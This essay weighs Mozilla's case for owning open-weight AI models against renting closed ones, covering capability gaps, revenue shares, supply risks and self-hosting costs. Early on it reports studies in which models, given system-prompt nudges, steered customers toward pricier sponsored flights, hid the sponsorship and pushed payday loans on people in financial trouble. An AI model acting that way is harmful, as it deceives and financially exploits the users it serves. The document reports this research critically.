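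OpenAI had understandable reasons for retiring GPT-4o, as old models take up computers that could be running new ones. But if GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its admirers could have found another company to host it. Instead, they could only ask OpenAI to change its mind, which it did once.

### Sponsored recommendations

Users notice when prices rise or a service shuts down. Krikorian also worries about assistants that serve someone else's interests without the user knowing, and in June he cited new research from Princeton and the University of Washington as confirmation.

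*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, both closed ones such as GPT and Claude and open-weight ones such as Qwen and Llama. Each model played a booking assistant on a travel site. The researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the customer's first message, to tell the model that the site had deals with certain airlines and to encourage it to favour them, without requiring it to. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model had to recommend either a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

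Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor.

To see what was driving the choice, the researchers varied the customer's wealth and the site's commission and fitted this formula:

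log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's baseline tendency, β the weight it gives to the customer's money and γ the weight it gives to the company's. Suppose the flights cost $600 and $1,350. The middle fraction is −1.5 for a customer with $500 and about −0.004 for one with $200,000, so a model with a high β will avoid recommending the $1,350 flight to the first customer but not to the second. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. They tended to follow instructions rather than pursue the commission, and relented when the customer plainly couldn't pay.

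In another test, when a customer asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline, the models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. They didn't invent facts about the flights, but on average they hid the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was comparatively good at recommending the cheap flight, hid the sponsorship 98% of the time. In a separate test, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders if this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the loans, but the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time.

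Krikorian described the findings to Tech Policy Press as if assistants already favoured sponsored products when people ask for advice, but he left out that the researchers had told the models to do so. The study is good evidence that a company could get most models to do this with a few sentences of instruction, but it doesn't show that any assistant on the market does. The temptation exists, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that assistants have no fiduciary duty, the obligation that makes a lawyer put the client's interests first, so an assistant could favour an advertiser without the user knowing. In September, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of the product advice that popular chatbots give, still described their neutrality as unclear.

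Owning the model doesn't solve this by itself. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, most of them small enough for an organisation to run itself. On average, these models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, with rates from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. They promoted payday lenders in 96% of trials. The averages are rough because the researchers used another AI model to classify the replies, and the 47% rose to 65% or 71% when they gave the same replies to different classifiers.

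Who writes the system prompt matters most. A clinic that writes its own has no reason to put a sponsor in it, and it can write its own whether it rents or owns the model. Someone using a travel site's assistant gains nothing if the site runs an open-weight model, because the site still writes the prompt.

Users have some defence too. Maier and colleagues added a sentence of fewer than 30 tokens to the customer's message, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% on the open-weight models and to zero on the two OpenAI models they tried. The researchers credit the table, but the instruction to pick the cheapest flight may explain most of the drop, since a similar instruction without a table reduced the rate to 2% on the open-weight models. That instruction is less useful for choices such as a physiotherapist, where people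 usually don't want the cheapest option.

### Four powers of an owner

"Owning" a model can mean being able to keep using it, inspect it, change it, or move to another supplier without starting again. People can have some of these abilities without the others.

| Way of getting AI | Keep using | Inspect | Change | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a closed assistant | No | No | Settings only | Difficult if notes and history are in the app |
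| Closed model through an API | No | No | If the developer offers further training | To a different model, after testing |
| Open-weight model at a hosting firm | Yes, by saving a copy | Weights only | If licence and host allow | Same model, another host |
| Open-weight model on one's own machines | Yes | Weights only | If the licence allows | Yes |
| Open source AI in the strict sense, on one's own machines | Yes | Weights, code and a description of the data | Yes, even by retraining from scratch | Yes |

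The clearest gain from having a model's weights is being able to keep using that model. An API customer may get a different model from month to month under the same name. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o promoted sponsored flights less than it had in the earlier study. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime and call it "a moving target", but they also ran the experiment somewhat differently. With a downloaded copy, they could have ruled out a change to the model.

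Inspection is the weakest of the four. The owner of a downloaded model can read every number in the file and still not know what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Even the full training code and data wouldn't make those numbers easy to interpret. In both studies, the sponsor's wishes were in the system prompt, where whoever runs the model can read them. A developer could instead train the model to prefer certain products, and an owner might notice only by comparing its answers to many questions with those of other models.

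Whether users can change a model depends partly on its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, doesn't grant companies based in the European Union the right to use the model's weights directly. A clinic in Lyon could download the weights but wouldn't have permission to run or adapt them.

Owners also need chips, which almost none of them can make. A government can't recall a published model, but it can still restrict the hardware. The Biden administration adopted a rule that capped chip exports to many countries, and the Trump administration repealed it in May 2025. An organisation's existing chips will keep working, but it may have trouble replacing them or buying more.

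Krikorian's own example of ownership also fits the metaphor poorly. He told Tech Policy Press that ownership should work like Signal, the encrypted messaging service, which can't give users' messages to the police because it can't read them. But Signal's users don't own its servers, and they would lose the service if Signal closed. Krikorian admires a provider that has designed its system so that it can't betray its users. This protection is different from the four in the table, and it may matter more than any of them to a clinic with patient files. A hosted AI service could in principle offer it too.

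### The case for renting

A clinic that rents doesn't have to buy equipment before it knows whether the doctors will use the assistant, and it can cancel if they don't. It also gets better models almost as soon as they are released. Anthropic's customers could try Fable 5 on the day of its release, while a clinic with its own model would have had to wait for a comparable open one, then install and test it. But the supplier often decides when to upgrade, and a doctor who has learned where the old model makes mistakes may not want a replacement that makes different ones.

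Suppliers also do security work that few customers could match. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Company staff, governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Most of this effort prevents misuse of the model and does little to protect a customer's records. Still, a company with those resources can probably monitor its servers for intruders better than a clinic with one general IT technician.

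Competition also protects renters, and it has worked reasonably well. OpenClaw's users could switch to another company's model when Anthropic raised the price. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days because it didn't want to lose the people who missed it. When Fable disappeared, GPT-5.5 was still available. A company that treats its customers badly risks losing them, at least while several others sell something nearly as good.

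Switching companies protects customers from a supplier better than from a government. In the same weeks, US officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A clinic outside the United States that switched from one American company to the other would have faced restrictions from the same government. It could guard against this fairly cheaply by renting the best closed model for daily use, keeping a copy of an open-weight model in reserve, and arranging for someone to run it. The reserve is useful only if the open model can do the clinic's work.

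## Have open models caught up with closed ones?

Krikorian wrote in January 2026 that the capability gap between open and closed models "is closing fast", but it had widened over the previous year. Open models nearly matched the best closed ones early in 2025, fell back, and gained ground again from July 2026, when Chinese companies released several very strong models. By October the best of them was less than two months behind on one broad index, but open models were still six or seven months behind in cybersecurity.

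### Where Mozilla's 3% comes from

Mozilla made its fullest case in its July 2026 report, *The State of Open Source AI*. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026), Mozilla drew on a developer survey, Linux Foundation research, public filings and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In its announcement, Mozilla wrote that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and that the gap with systems like ChatGPT and Claude "has narrowed to just 3%".

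*Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) lists the report's own figures. Closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, by 0.5 in August 2024, and by almost nothing in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The lead then grew to 3.3 points. The gap is therefore smaller than at the start of 2024 but larger than at the start of 2025, and the announcement mentions only the narrowing.

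Mozilla almost certainly took the 3.3 figure from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which has the same numbers for August 2024 and March 2026. The report uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores similar to chess ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,454. The difference is 49 points, or about 3.3% of Claude's score.

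That percentage doesn't mean much, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model without changing any prediction about who would win, and the gap would shrink to 2%. The difference in points is more useful. Under the standard chess formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win this share of the votes:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Date | Closed model's lead on Arena | Votes it should win against the best open model |
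|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 174 points | 73% |
| August 2024 | 7 points | 51% |
| February 2025 | 5 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | 49 points | 57% |

A 57% share is a modest advantage, and it measures only which answers people like. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies adapt their models to Arena. Critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4, an open-weight model, to improve its ranking, but Meta disputed the accusation.

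The overall figure also doesn't show how much the gap varies by task. Mozilla found open models at or near parity in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but behind in reasoning, finding facts in very long texts, and complex agent tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests agents on jobs they carry out by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.4% of the time and the best open model 67.9% (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*), which means the open model failed almost twice as often. The Open Source Initiative described the same report more carefully than Mozilla did, writing of a 3% gap "by some measures".

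A clinic that uses an assistant to search ten pages of notes may never notice the gap between open and closed models. Open models are weakest at long, multi-step tasks, such as when the clinic wants an agent to read a 600-page record, find the missing blood test, book it and write to the patient.

### How many months behind?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

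The word "significantly" means this estimate favors open models. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months, using data from January 2023 to October 2025, so its estimates do not show the gap closing.

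Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Companies with closed models don't release all their best ones, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. Developers can tune their models for a public benchmark, and its questions can leak into the training text. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, which agrees with the Arena ratings.

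Later studies of particular skills found similar lags. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in the same field at six to seven months. Epoch AI had earlier reported a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

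The best support for Krikorian comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found in August that open models were taking about half as long to catch up with each new generation. Releases in the following months fit that finding better than they fit Epoch AI's overall average, whose data end in May.

### From Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes another combined score, the Intelligence Index. The April scores come from the company's *Kimi K2.6* (2026), the June scores from a chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and the July scores from the company's announcement of Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who tries out new models on his blog, reported the October scores.

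| 2026 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kimi K2.6: 54 | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI: 57 | 3 |
| June | GLM-5.2: 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 9 |
| July | Kimi K3: 57 | Claude Opus 5: 61 | 4 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 (weights promised by 4 November) | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 3 |

Only the gaps are worth comparing across rows, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing old tests with harder ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September, according to The Code, a newsletter that reprinted the results. Its score is 57 on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, which the company updated after a newer version came out.

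The gap depends heavily on who released a model last. It was 9 points in June, a week after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and 3 points in April and October, when Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had just launched a new model. The choice of week can therefore make open models look as if they have caught up or as if they haven't. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in the period it covers.

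In October, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. No closed model had reached 55 in September's results, so on this index Moonshot was less than two months behind. Willison wrote that no open-weight or soon-to-be-open model had scored so highly against the leaders before.

Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't keep that place for long. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked first and second. Because Kimi was already behind Claude Opus 5.5 in October, it can now be fourth at best.

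Mozilla appears to have adopted this index too. NeuronFeed, an automated news digest, describes what looks like a later edition of the report, with a gap of 4 points instead of 3.3%. According to the digest, Kimi K3's largest deficit was on expert-graded professional tasks, where Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 rating points. If that scale works like Arena's, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time, although only 3 points separate the two models on the overall index.

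### Why 3% and ten months can both be right

Points and months measure the same distance in different units, and the leaders' rate of progress converts one into the other:

gap in points ≈ lag in months × points the leaders gain each month

In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. By then, closed companies had raised the top score from 51 to 60, a gain of more than 2.5 points a month. The open model was therefore 3.4 months and 9 points behind.

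Two reasonable tests put GLM-5 just behind the leader and most of a year behind. It was 3.3% behind on Arena, but its score of 147 in Epoch AI's data is the same as that of o3, which OpenAI released ten months earlier, in April 2025. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain by several points, and GLM-5 was not the best open model on its index at the time.

For some users the delay hardly matters. If last spring's models could find a kidney result and point to the right page, a clinic loses little by using one of them now. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. Krikorian told Axios that using the most advanced AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and an investor quoted in the article expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries.

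The strongest evidence for this view comes from a fairly small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in August. It has 27 billion parameters and scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, according to Willison. That is one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters and was the best open model two months earlier. In his January post, Krikorian had described even smaller models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, as good enough for specific tasks. Qwen's score supports his case better than any evidence he had then.

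The delay matters more to customers who compete on the quality of their AI. A software company can't comfortably wait six months if its rivals' agents finish twice as many jobs. These buyers also tend to pay the most, which helps explain why companies that sell closed models still earn nearly all the money.

### What could widen the gap again

These comparisons all leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI can use theirs to help develop new ones, while an open developer has to rely on models it has built itself or can rent.

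Some evidence suggests that this already matters. In November, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* used figures from OpenAI and found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen text had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

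If the leaders speed up, open models can fall further behind without slowing down. Suppose the leaders gain 1.5 points a month and open models are four months behind, a gap of 6 points. If the leaders' pace doubles and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 12 points. Open developers would have to double their pace to keep it at 6. They may speed up somewhat, since they also use AI in their research, and October's scores show no sign of a growing gap among released models.

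They also have far less computing power. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out almost six months later and scored slightly lower. Moonshot's result is impressive, but following usually takes fewer resources than leading, because the follower already knows that something can work.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, highlights training on private environments. An environment is a practice setting, such as a mock hospital booking system, where a model attempts a job many times while a program scores the results. Open developers can copy methods from a rival's papers, but they can't download environments the rival keeps private. Agents learn much of their work in such environments, so keeping them private could preserve the closed companies' lead in the tasks where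 Mozilla found it largest.

### A third of use and 4% of revenue

In its July announcement, Mozilla wrote that open models "power roughly a third of real-world AI usage" and capture only 4% of the revenue. Both figures come from OpenRouter, which lets programmers reach many companies' models through one API, but they cover different periods. Open models accounted for roughly a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. The 4% revenue share covers May to September 2025, when open models handled only about a fifth of use.

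A study of OpenRouter by the researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue is the fuller source on revenue. Shrivastava gives Mozilla's version of the findings, including that closed models cost nearly six times as much for broadly similar quality. This price difference accounts for the low revenue share. If open models do a fifth of the work at a sixth of the price, they earn one dollar for every 24 that closed models earn, or 4% of the total. If they did a third of the work at the same relative price, they would earn about 8%. By pairing a third with 4%, Mozilla therefore makes the imbalance look roughly twice as bad as it probably was.

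Mozilla also estimates that businesses could save $24.8 billion a year by moving suitable work to cheaper open models, a figure Carey traces to Nagle and Yue. The estimate extrapolates from one marketplace, OpenRouter, so it depends on the assumption that other customers are like OpenRouter's. It also holds only if customers who pay six times as much get little for the extra money. Some of them are buying support and help with compliance, where Mozilla concedes that closed services lead.

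OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. It handles only 1 to 2% of the world's language-model tokens and attracts people who want open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology podcast. Its data leave out companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic and people who chat with ChatGPT. They also leave out people who run open models on their own machines or buy directly from a hosting firm. This missing open use may be large. SemiAnalysis reported in August that Fireworks, a hosting firm, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

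Even within OpenRouter, the answer depends on whether one counts tokens or requests. In June 2026 the five models with the most tokens all had open weights, according to Shrivastava. (One of them, Owl Alpha, was a "stealth" model that its developer was testing anonymously, so its weights were probably not available to download.) Closed models led by requests. Google alone had 28.7%, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 20%. Agents explain much of the difference, since one coding job can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions. Free models also tend to rise in rankings by volume. Tencent, another Chinese technology company, offered its Hy3 model free on OpenRouter for two weeks in July.

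Open models benefit customers more than their revenue suggests. The price of using a model about as good as GPT-4 has fallen from $20 per million tokens three years ago to about $0.40 today. Mozilla's report attributes much of that drop to open models, because competition from Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models forced the rest of the market to cut prices in 2024. Even customers who have only used closed models have benefited. But low token prices don't pay for training, and the developers of open models get only part of the 4% because hosting firms also sell the same models.

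### Will companies keep releasing their best models?

In the strategy it drew up in 2025, Mozilla listed "Open models disappear" among the threats that would make the strategy obsolete. Mozilla trains no large models itself, so it depends on other companies to keep releasing them. Most of the important ones are Chinese companies. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, concluded in July that no Western open model was as capable as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

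| Developer | What it has done with its best models |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing it; promised K3.1 Pro's by 4 November |
| DeepSeek | Published the weights of V4 Pro and its August update |
| Z.ai | Published GLM-5.2's weights three days after subscribers got it; launched GLM-5.4 in November without weights |
| Alibaba | Kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May, then chose open weights for Qwen 3.8 Max in July |
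| Tencent | Published the weights of Hy3 in July and Hy4 Preview in August |
| Meta | Had the best open model in August 2024; launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then released another open-weight model in August |
| OpenAI and Google | Keep their best models closed but publish weaker open ones |

No developer in the table has given up open weights entirely, but Meta and Alibaba have shown how quickly a company can change its mind. Z.ai, quoted by Willison, promised to publish GLM-5.4's weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening", but gave no date. Several Chinese companies now sell access to a new model first and publish the weights later, so they initially have no competing hosts. They could lengthen the delay before publishing from days to months without announcing that they had stopped being open.

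Chinese companies' reasons for publishing their models could change. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses less by letting others run it, and it gains users it could not have reached. Moonshot would have less reason to share its models if it had plenty of chips. Mozilla's report gives a similar explanation for China as a whole. Open weights let Chinese companies win developers around the world while users supply the hardware, which softens the effect of American restrictions on chip exports.

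The Chinese government currently favours open source. Xi Jinping said in a speech that China should seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". Willison reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson suggested the speech may have influenced Alibaba's reversal on Qwen. If so, Alibaba could reverse course again if the government's position changes.

Moonshot is also looking for ways to earn more from models it gives away. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to AI models and has revenue, including its affiliates', above $20 million in any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A clinic could still run K3 itself, but many of the hosts it might use instead would need Moonshot's permission. Competition between hosts has also done little to lower K3's price so far. When K3's weights came out, OpenRouter listed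 seven providers, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

The United States could also interrupt the supply. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The accusation is hard to assess. Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot announced K3. That is very little time to shape a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, but a developer could use a rival's answers in the final stage of training. Sanctions might matter more to an American or European clinic than whether the accusation is true. The clinic's copy of K3 would still run, but hosting firms might drop the model and lawyers might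 advise against using it.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, a clinic could keep using Qwen 3.8 27B to search its files for years, but Mozilla would be making tools for models that fell further behind closed ones each month. The Western alternatives are improving from a low base. The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a small and efficient open-weight model, on 20 November. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 20.

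## What does it take to run an open model oneself?

Most developers who add AI to their software already use open models. In a May 2026 survey for Mozilla, 79% of respondents did, but only about half of those had one in production, serving real users. Krikorian calls the main obstacle to open AI "a developer experience problem" and proposes making it easier to get started, but most of the work of moving a model into production comes after the first API call.

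To use a closed model, the clinic's programmer writes a few lines of code that load the developer's software library, supply a secret key identifying the customer, name a model and pass in the text. Using an open model on the clinic's own machine takes almost the same code, because the common programs for running such models accept requests in OpenAI's format. The programmer changes the model's name and the address where requests are sent, but someone now has to maintain the machine.

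### From a downloaded file to a working service

The clinic first needs a chip with enough memory. The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Qwen 3.8 27B, the small model that nearly matched much larger ones in August, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at the usual precision of 2 bytes each. That fits on one 96-gigabyte workstation card, with room for the text the model is working on.

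Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so holding them requires 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, renting 18 chips costs about $36,000 a month. Although anyone may download K3, few organisations can afford to run it themselves.

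The next requirement is serving software, such as the open source program vLLM, which loads the weights and handles requests. The chip has to read all 54 gigabytes of Qwen's weights to write one token. A card that reads 1.8 terabytes a second therefore writes about 33 tokens a second for a single doctor, and a 300-token answer takes nine seconds. If twenty doctors ask at once, the software can group their requests so that each pass through the weights produces a token for each doctor.

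Good serving software can save a lot of money. Carey reports that the payments company Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM, and now handles 50 million requests a day on a third of the chips it needed before. Since Stripe apparently already had its own chips, much of that saving probably came from using them better rather than from leaving a closed API.

| Job | What the self-hosting clinic does | With a closed API |
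|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Buys or rents chips, plus a spare in case one fails | The developer does it |
| Serving software | Installs it, tunes it and restarts it after a crash | The developer does it |
| Access control | Decides who may use the assistant and which files each person may search | The developer checks the key; the clinic does the rest |
| Evaluation | Tests the model on its own questions before every change | The clinic does this too |
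| Safeguards | Adds filters against misuse and against instructions hidden in documents | The developer supplies some; the clinic may need more |
| Monitoring | Watches for slow answers, errors and intruders, and protects the logs | The developer watches the servers; the clinic watches the answers |
| Updates | Patches the software and chooses when to replace the model | The developer does it, on its own schedule |
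| Support | Finds someone who will answer at night | Depends on the contract |

A closed API therefore removes the first two jobs and much of the last four, but it leaves the clinic with most of access control and evaluation. The clinic might evaluate the assistant by collecting 200 real questions with known answers and running them again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the search software. Otherwise, the clinic may not notice if a change makes the assistant worse at reading kidney results. Access control is incomplete everywhere. Mozilla's July report, as Carey summarises it, describes checking an agent's identity as largely solved, but there is still no portable standard for defining what an agent may do unattended.

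Software needs continual updates, and the work involved is easy to underestimate. Security patching is the most persistent difficulty with open source software at organisations of every size, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026). A fifth of organisations have no specific process for responding to published vulnerabilities, and 39% of large enterprises struggle to meet their own deadlines for fixing them. These figures cover open source software in general, but organisations that are slow to patch other software, such as databases, will probably be slow to patch their model servers too.

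The people who write those patches may also stop. Lazzaro (2026) points out in *Why Pinterest is going all in on open-source AI* that individuals and small teams maintain much open source code, often without funding, and that AI tools are now flooding some of them with poor contributions. A clinic that is willing to let patient text leave the building can pay a hosting firm to handle the hardware, the serving software and most of the patching.

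### What the clinic would pay

The clinic uses about 26 million tokens a month under the earlier assumptions (200 questions a day, 250 days a year, 6,300 tokens a question).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The earlier example used these prices, so a question costs 1.5 cents and a month costs $62.50. OpenAI also sells a cheaper closed model for simple work, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, according to the price list in its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. If Luna can find the kidney test, the clinic's monthly bill is about $3.

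The example uses $0.40 per million tokens for an open model run by a hosting firm, which is the market price Mozilla gives for models about as good as GPT-4. Stronger open models can cost far more. Most hosts charged $3 and $15 for Kimi K3 in July, and at those prices a question would cost 2.25 cents, 50% more than with Sol.

Rent is a reasonable stand-in for what it would cost the clinic to own its hardware, because rent has to cover the purchase, electricity and space. A 96-gigabyte card typically rented for $1.46 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, or about $1,060 a month if it is always on. The clinic also needs some of an engineer's time, assumed here to cost $3,000 a month.

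Self-hosting pays once the clinic uses more than this many tokens a month:

break-even volume = fixed monthly cost ÷ saving per million tokens

The saving per million tokens is the outside price minus the extra cost of running them on the clinic's own card. That extra cost is zero here because the rent is the same whether the card is busy or idle. Against Sol, the clinic breaks even at $1,060 ÷ $2.38, or 445 million tokens.

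| Alternative to self-hosting | Average price per million tokens | Clinic's monthly bill | Break-even, card only | Break-even, card and engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | $2.38 | $62.50 | 445 million tokens | 1.7 billion |
| Open model at a hosting firm | $0.40 | $10.50 | 2.7 billion | 10.2 billion |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | $0.12 | $3 | 8.8 billion | 34 billion |

The clinic would need 13,000 questions a day, 65 times as many as it has now, before self-hosting became cheaper than Sol. Even without the engineer's pay, it would need 17 times as many.

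Some of these volumes are also more than one card can handle. If a card processes 2,000 tokens a second, counting both reading and writing, it could handle 5.3 billion tokens a month running day and night, at $0.20 per million before the engineer's pay. The true speed depends heavily on the model and the software. Luna at $0.12 would still be cheaper, and adding cards wouldn't close the gap because each one adds its own rent. A company that could keep three cards fully busy with one part-time engineer would pay slightly less than the hosting firm's $0.40.

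The clinic can't come close to that, because 200 questions would keep the card busy for only about ten and a half minutes a day. The card would still cost $1,060, which works out at $40 per million tokens instead of $0.20. More questions would lower the cost per token, but a clinic that opens for eight hours on 250 days a year leaves its card idle 77% of the time, even if doctors keep it fully busy during opening hours. With the engineer included, the cost would then be $3.39 per million tokens, still more than Sol. Hosting firms can keep their cards busier because their customers' busy hours fall at different times.

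The clinic could cut the rent to about $240 a month by switching a rented card off at night, but doing so with a card it has bought wouldn't reduce the purchase price. The comparison also makes self-hosting look better than it should, because Sol's price is only $0.10 per million tokens for text it has recently processed. A second question about the same ten pages therefore costs about a third of a cent.

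For a small clinic, then, no improvement in developer tools will make self-hosting the cheaper option. The clinic might still pay $4,000 a month to keep patient text in its own building or to be sure that nobody can withdraw the model. Those are good reasons, but they differ from the "better deal" on which Krikorian bases his case.

### Pinterest's savings

The financial case is different for a large company such as Pinterest, an image-sharing site with 620 million monthly users. Krikorian's post cited "millions of dollars in savings" there, and he put the figure at $10 million in an interview with Turing Post.

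Pinterest's executives have mostly spoken in percentages:

- In November 2025, two months before Krikorian's post, chief executive Bill Ready told investors that "in early testing" the company was seeing "orders of magnitude reduction in cost", as BusinessGhana's *Pinterest CEO touts open source AI tremendous performance with reduced costs* reports.
- In January, Ready (2026) wrote that open models performed about as well as closed ones at 90% less cost.
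- On a later earnings call, which Gergely Orosz quotes in *The Pulse*, Ready put the cost per transaction at less than 8% of that of comparable closed models.

Savings in the millions of dollars are plausible. A 90% cut would have saved Pinterest $10 million if its bill for closed models was about $11 million, which is less than two cents a year for each monthly user. But when Krikorian wrote his post, Ready's claim to investors was based on tests, and the later percentages were reported by Pinterest itself. Those percentages also seem to cover only the cost of running the models, not the cost of the engineers who adapted them.

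Pinterest did substantial engineering on Qwen3-VL, an open model that handles images. According to VentureBeat, it used its own data to rebuild the part of the model that processes pictures. The company says this also made the model 30% more accurate. Few clinics have a team that could do the same, or enough data to make it worthwhile.

Pinterest told Lazzaro in March that it still used OpenAI for some features and for internal work such as coding. It also turned to Amazon for the hardware behind its open models, as Amazon's *How AWS custom silicon is helping Pinterest scale AI* describes. Pinterest controls those models but rents the computers they run on, much like a clinic that uses a hosting firm.

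Other large companies have saved money in the same way. Uber's most expensive open model costs $0.30 per code review, compared with $0.50 to $2.50 for the leading closed models, according to Gergely Orosz. Uber runs these open models through hosting services. It also cut the cost of each AI session by 52%, but open models were only one of many changes, such as sending simple jobs to cheaper models and storing repeated prompts.

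Orosz writes that the telecoms company AT&T cut its AI bill by 56%, but the executive he quotes said only that the cost of some tasks fell "by as much as 56%", with a 2% drop in quality. These examples support the economic case for open models at large companies, but they offer little evidence about whether a company should run its own hardware.

### Falling prices

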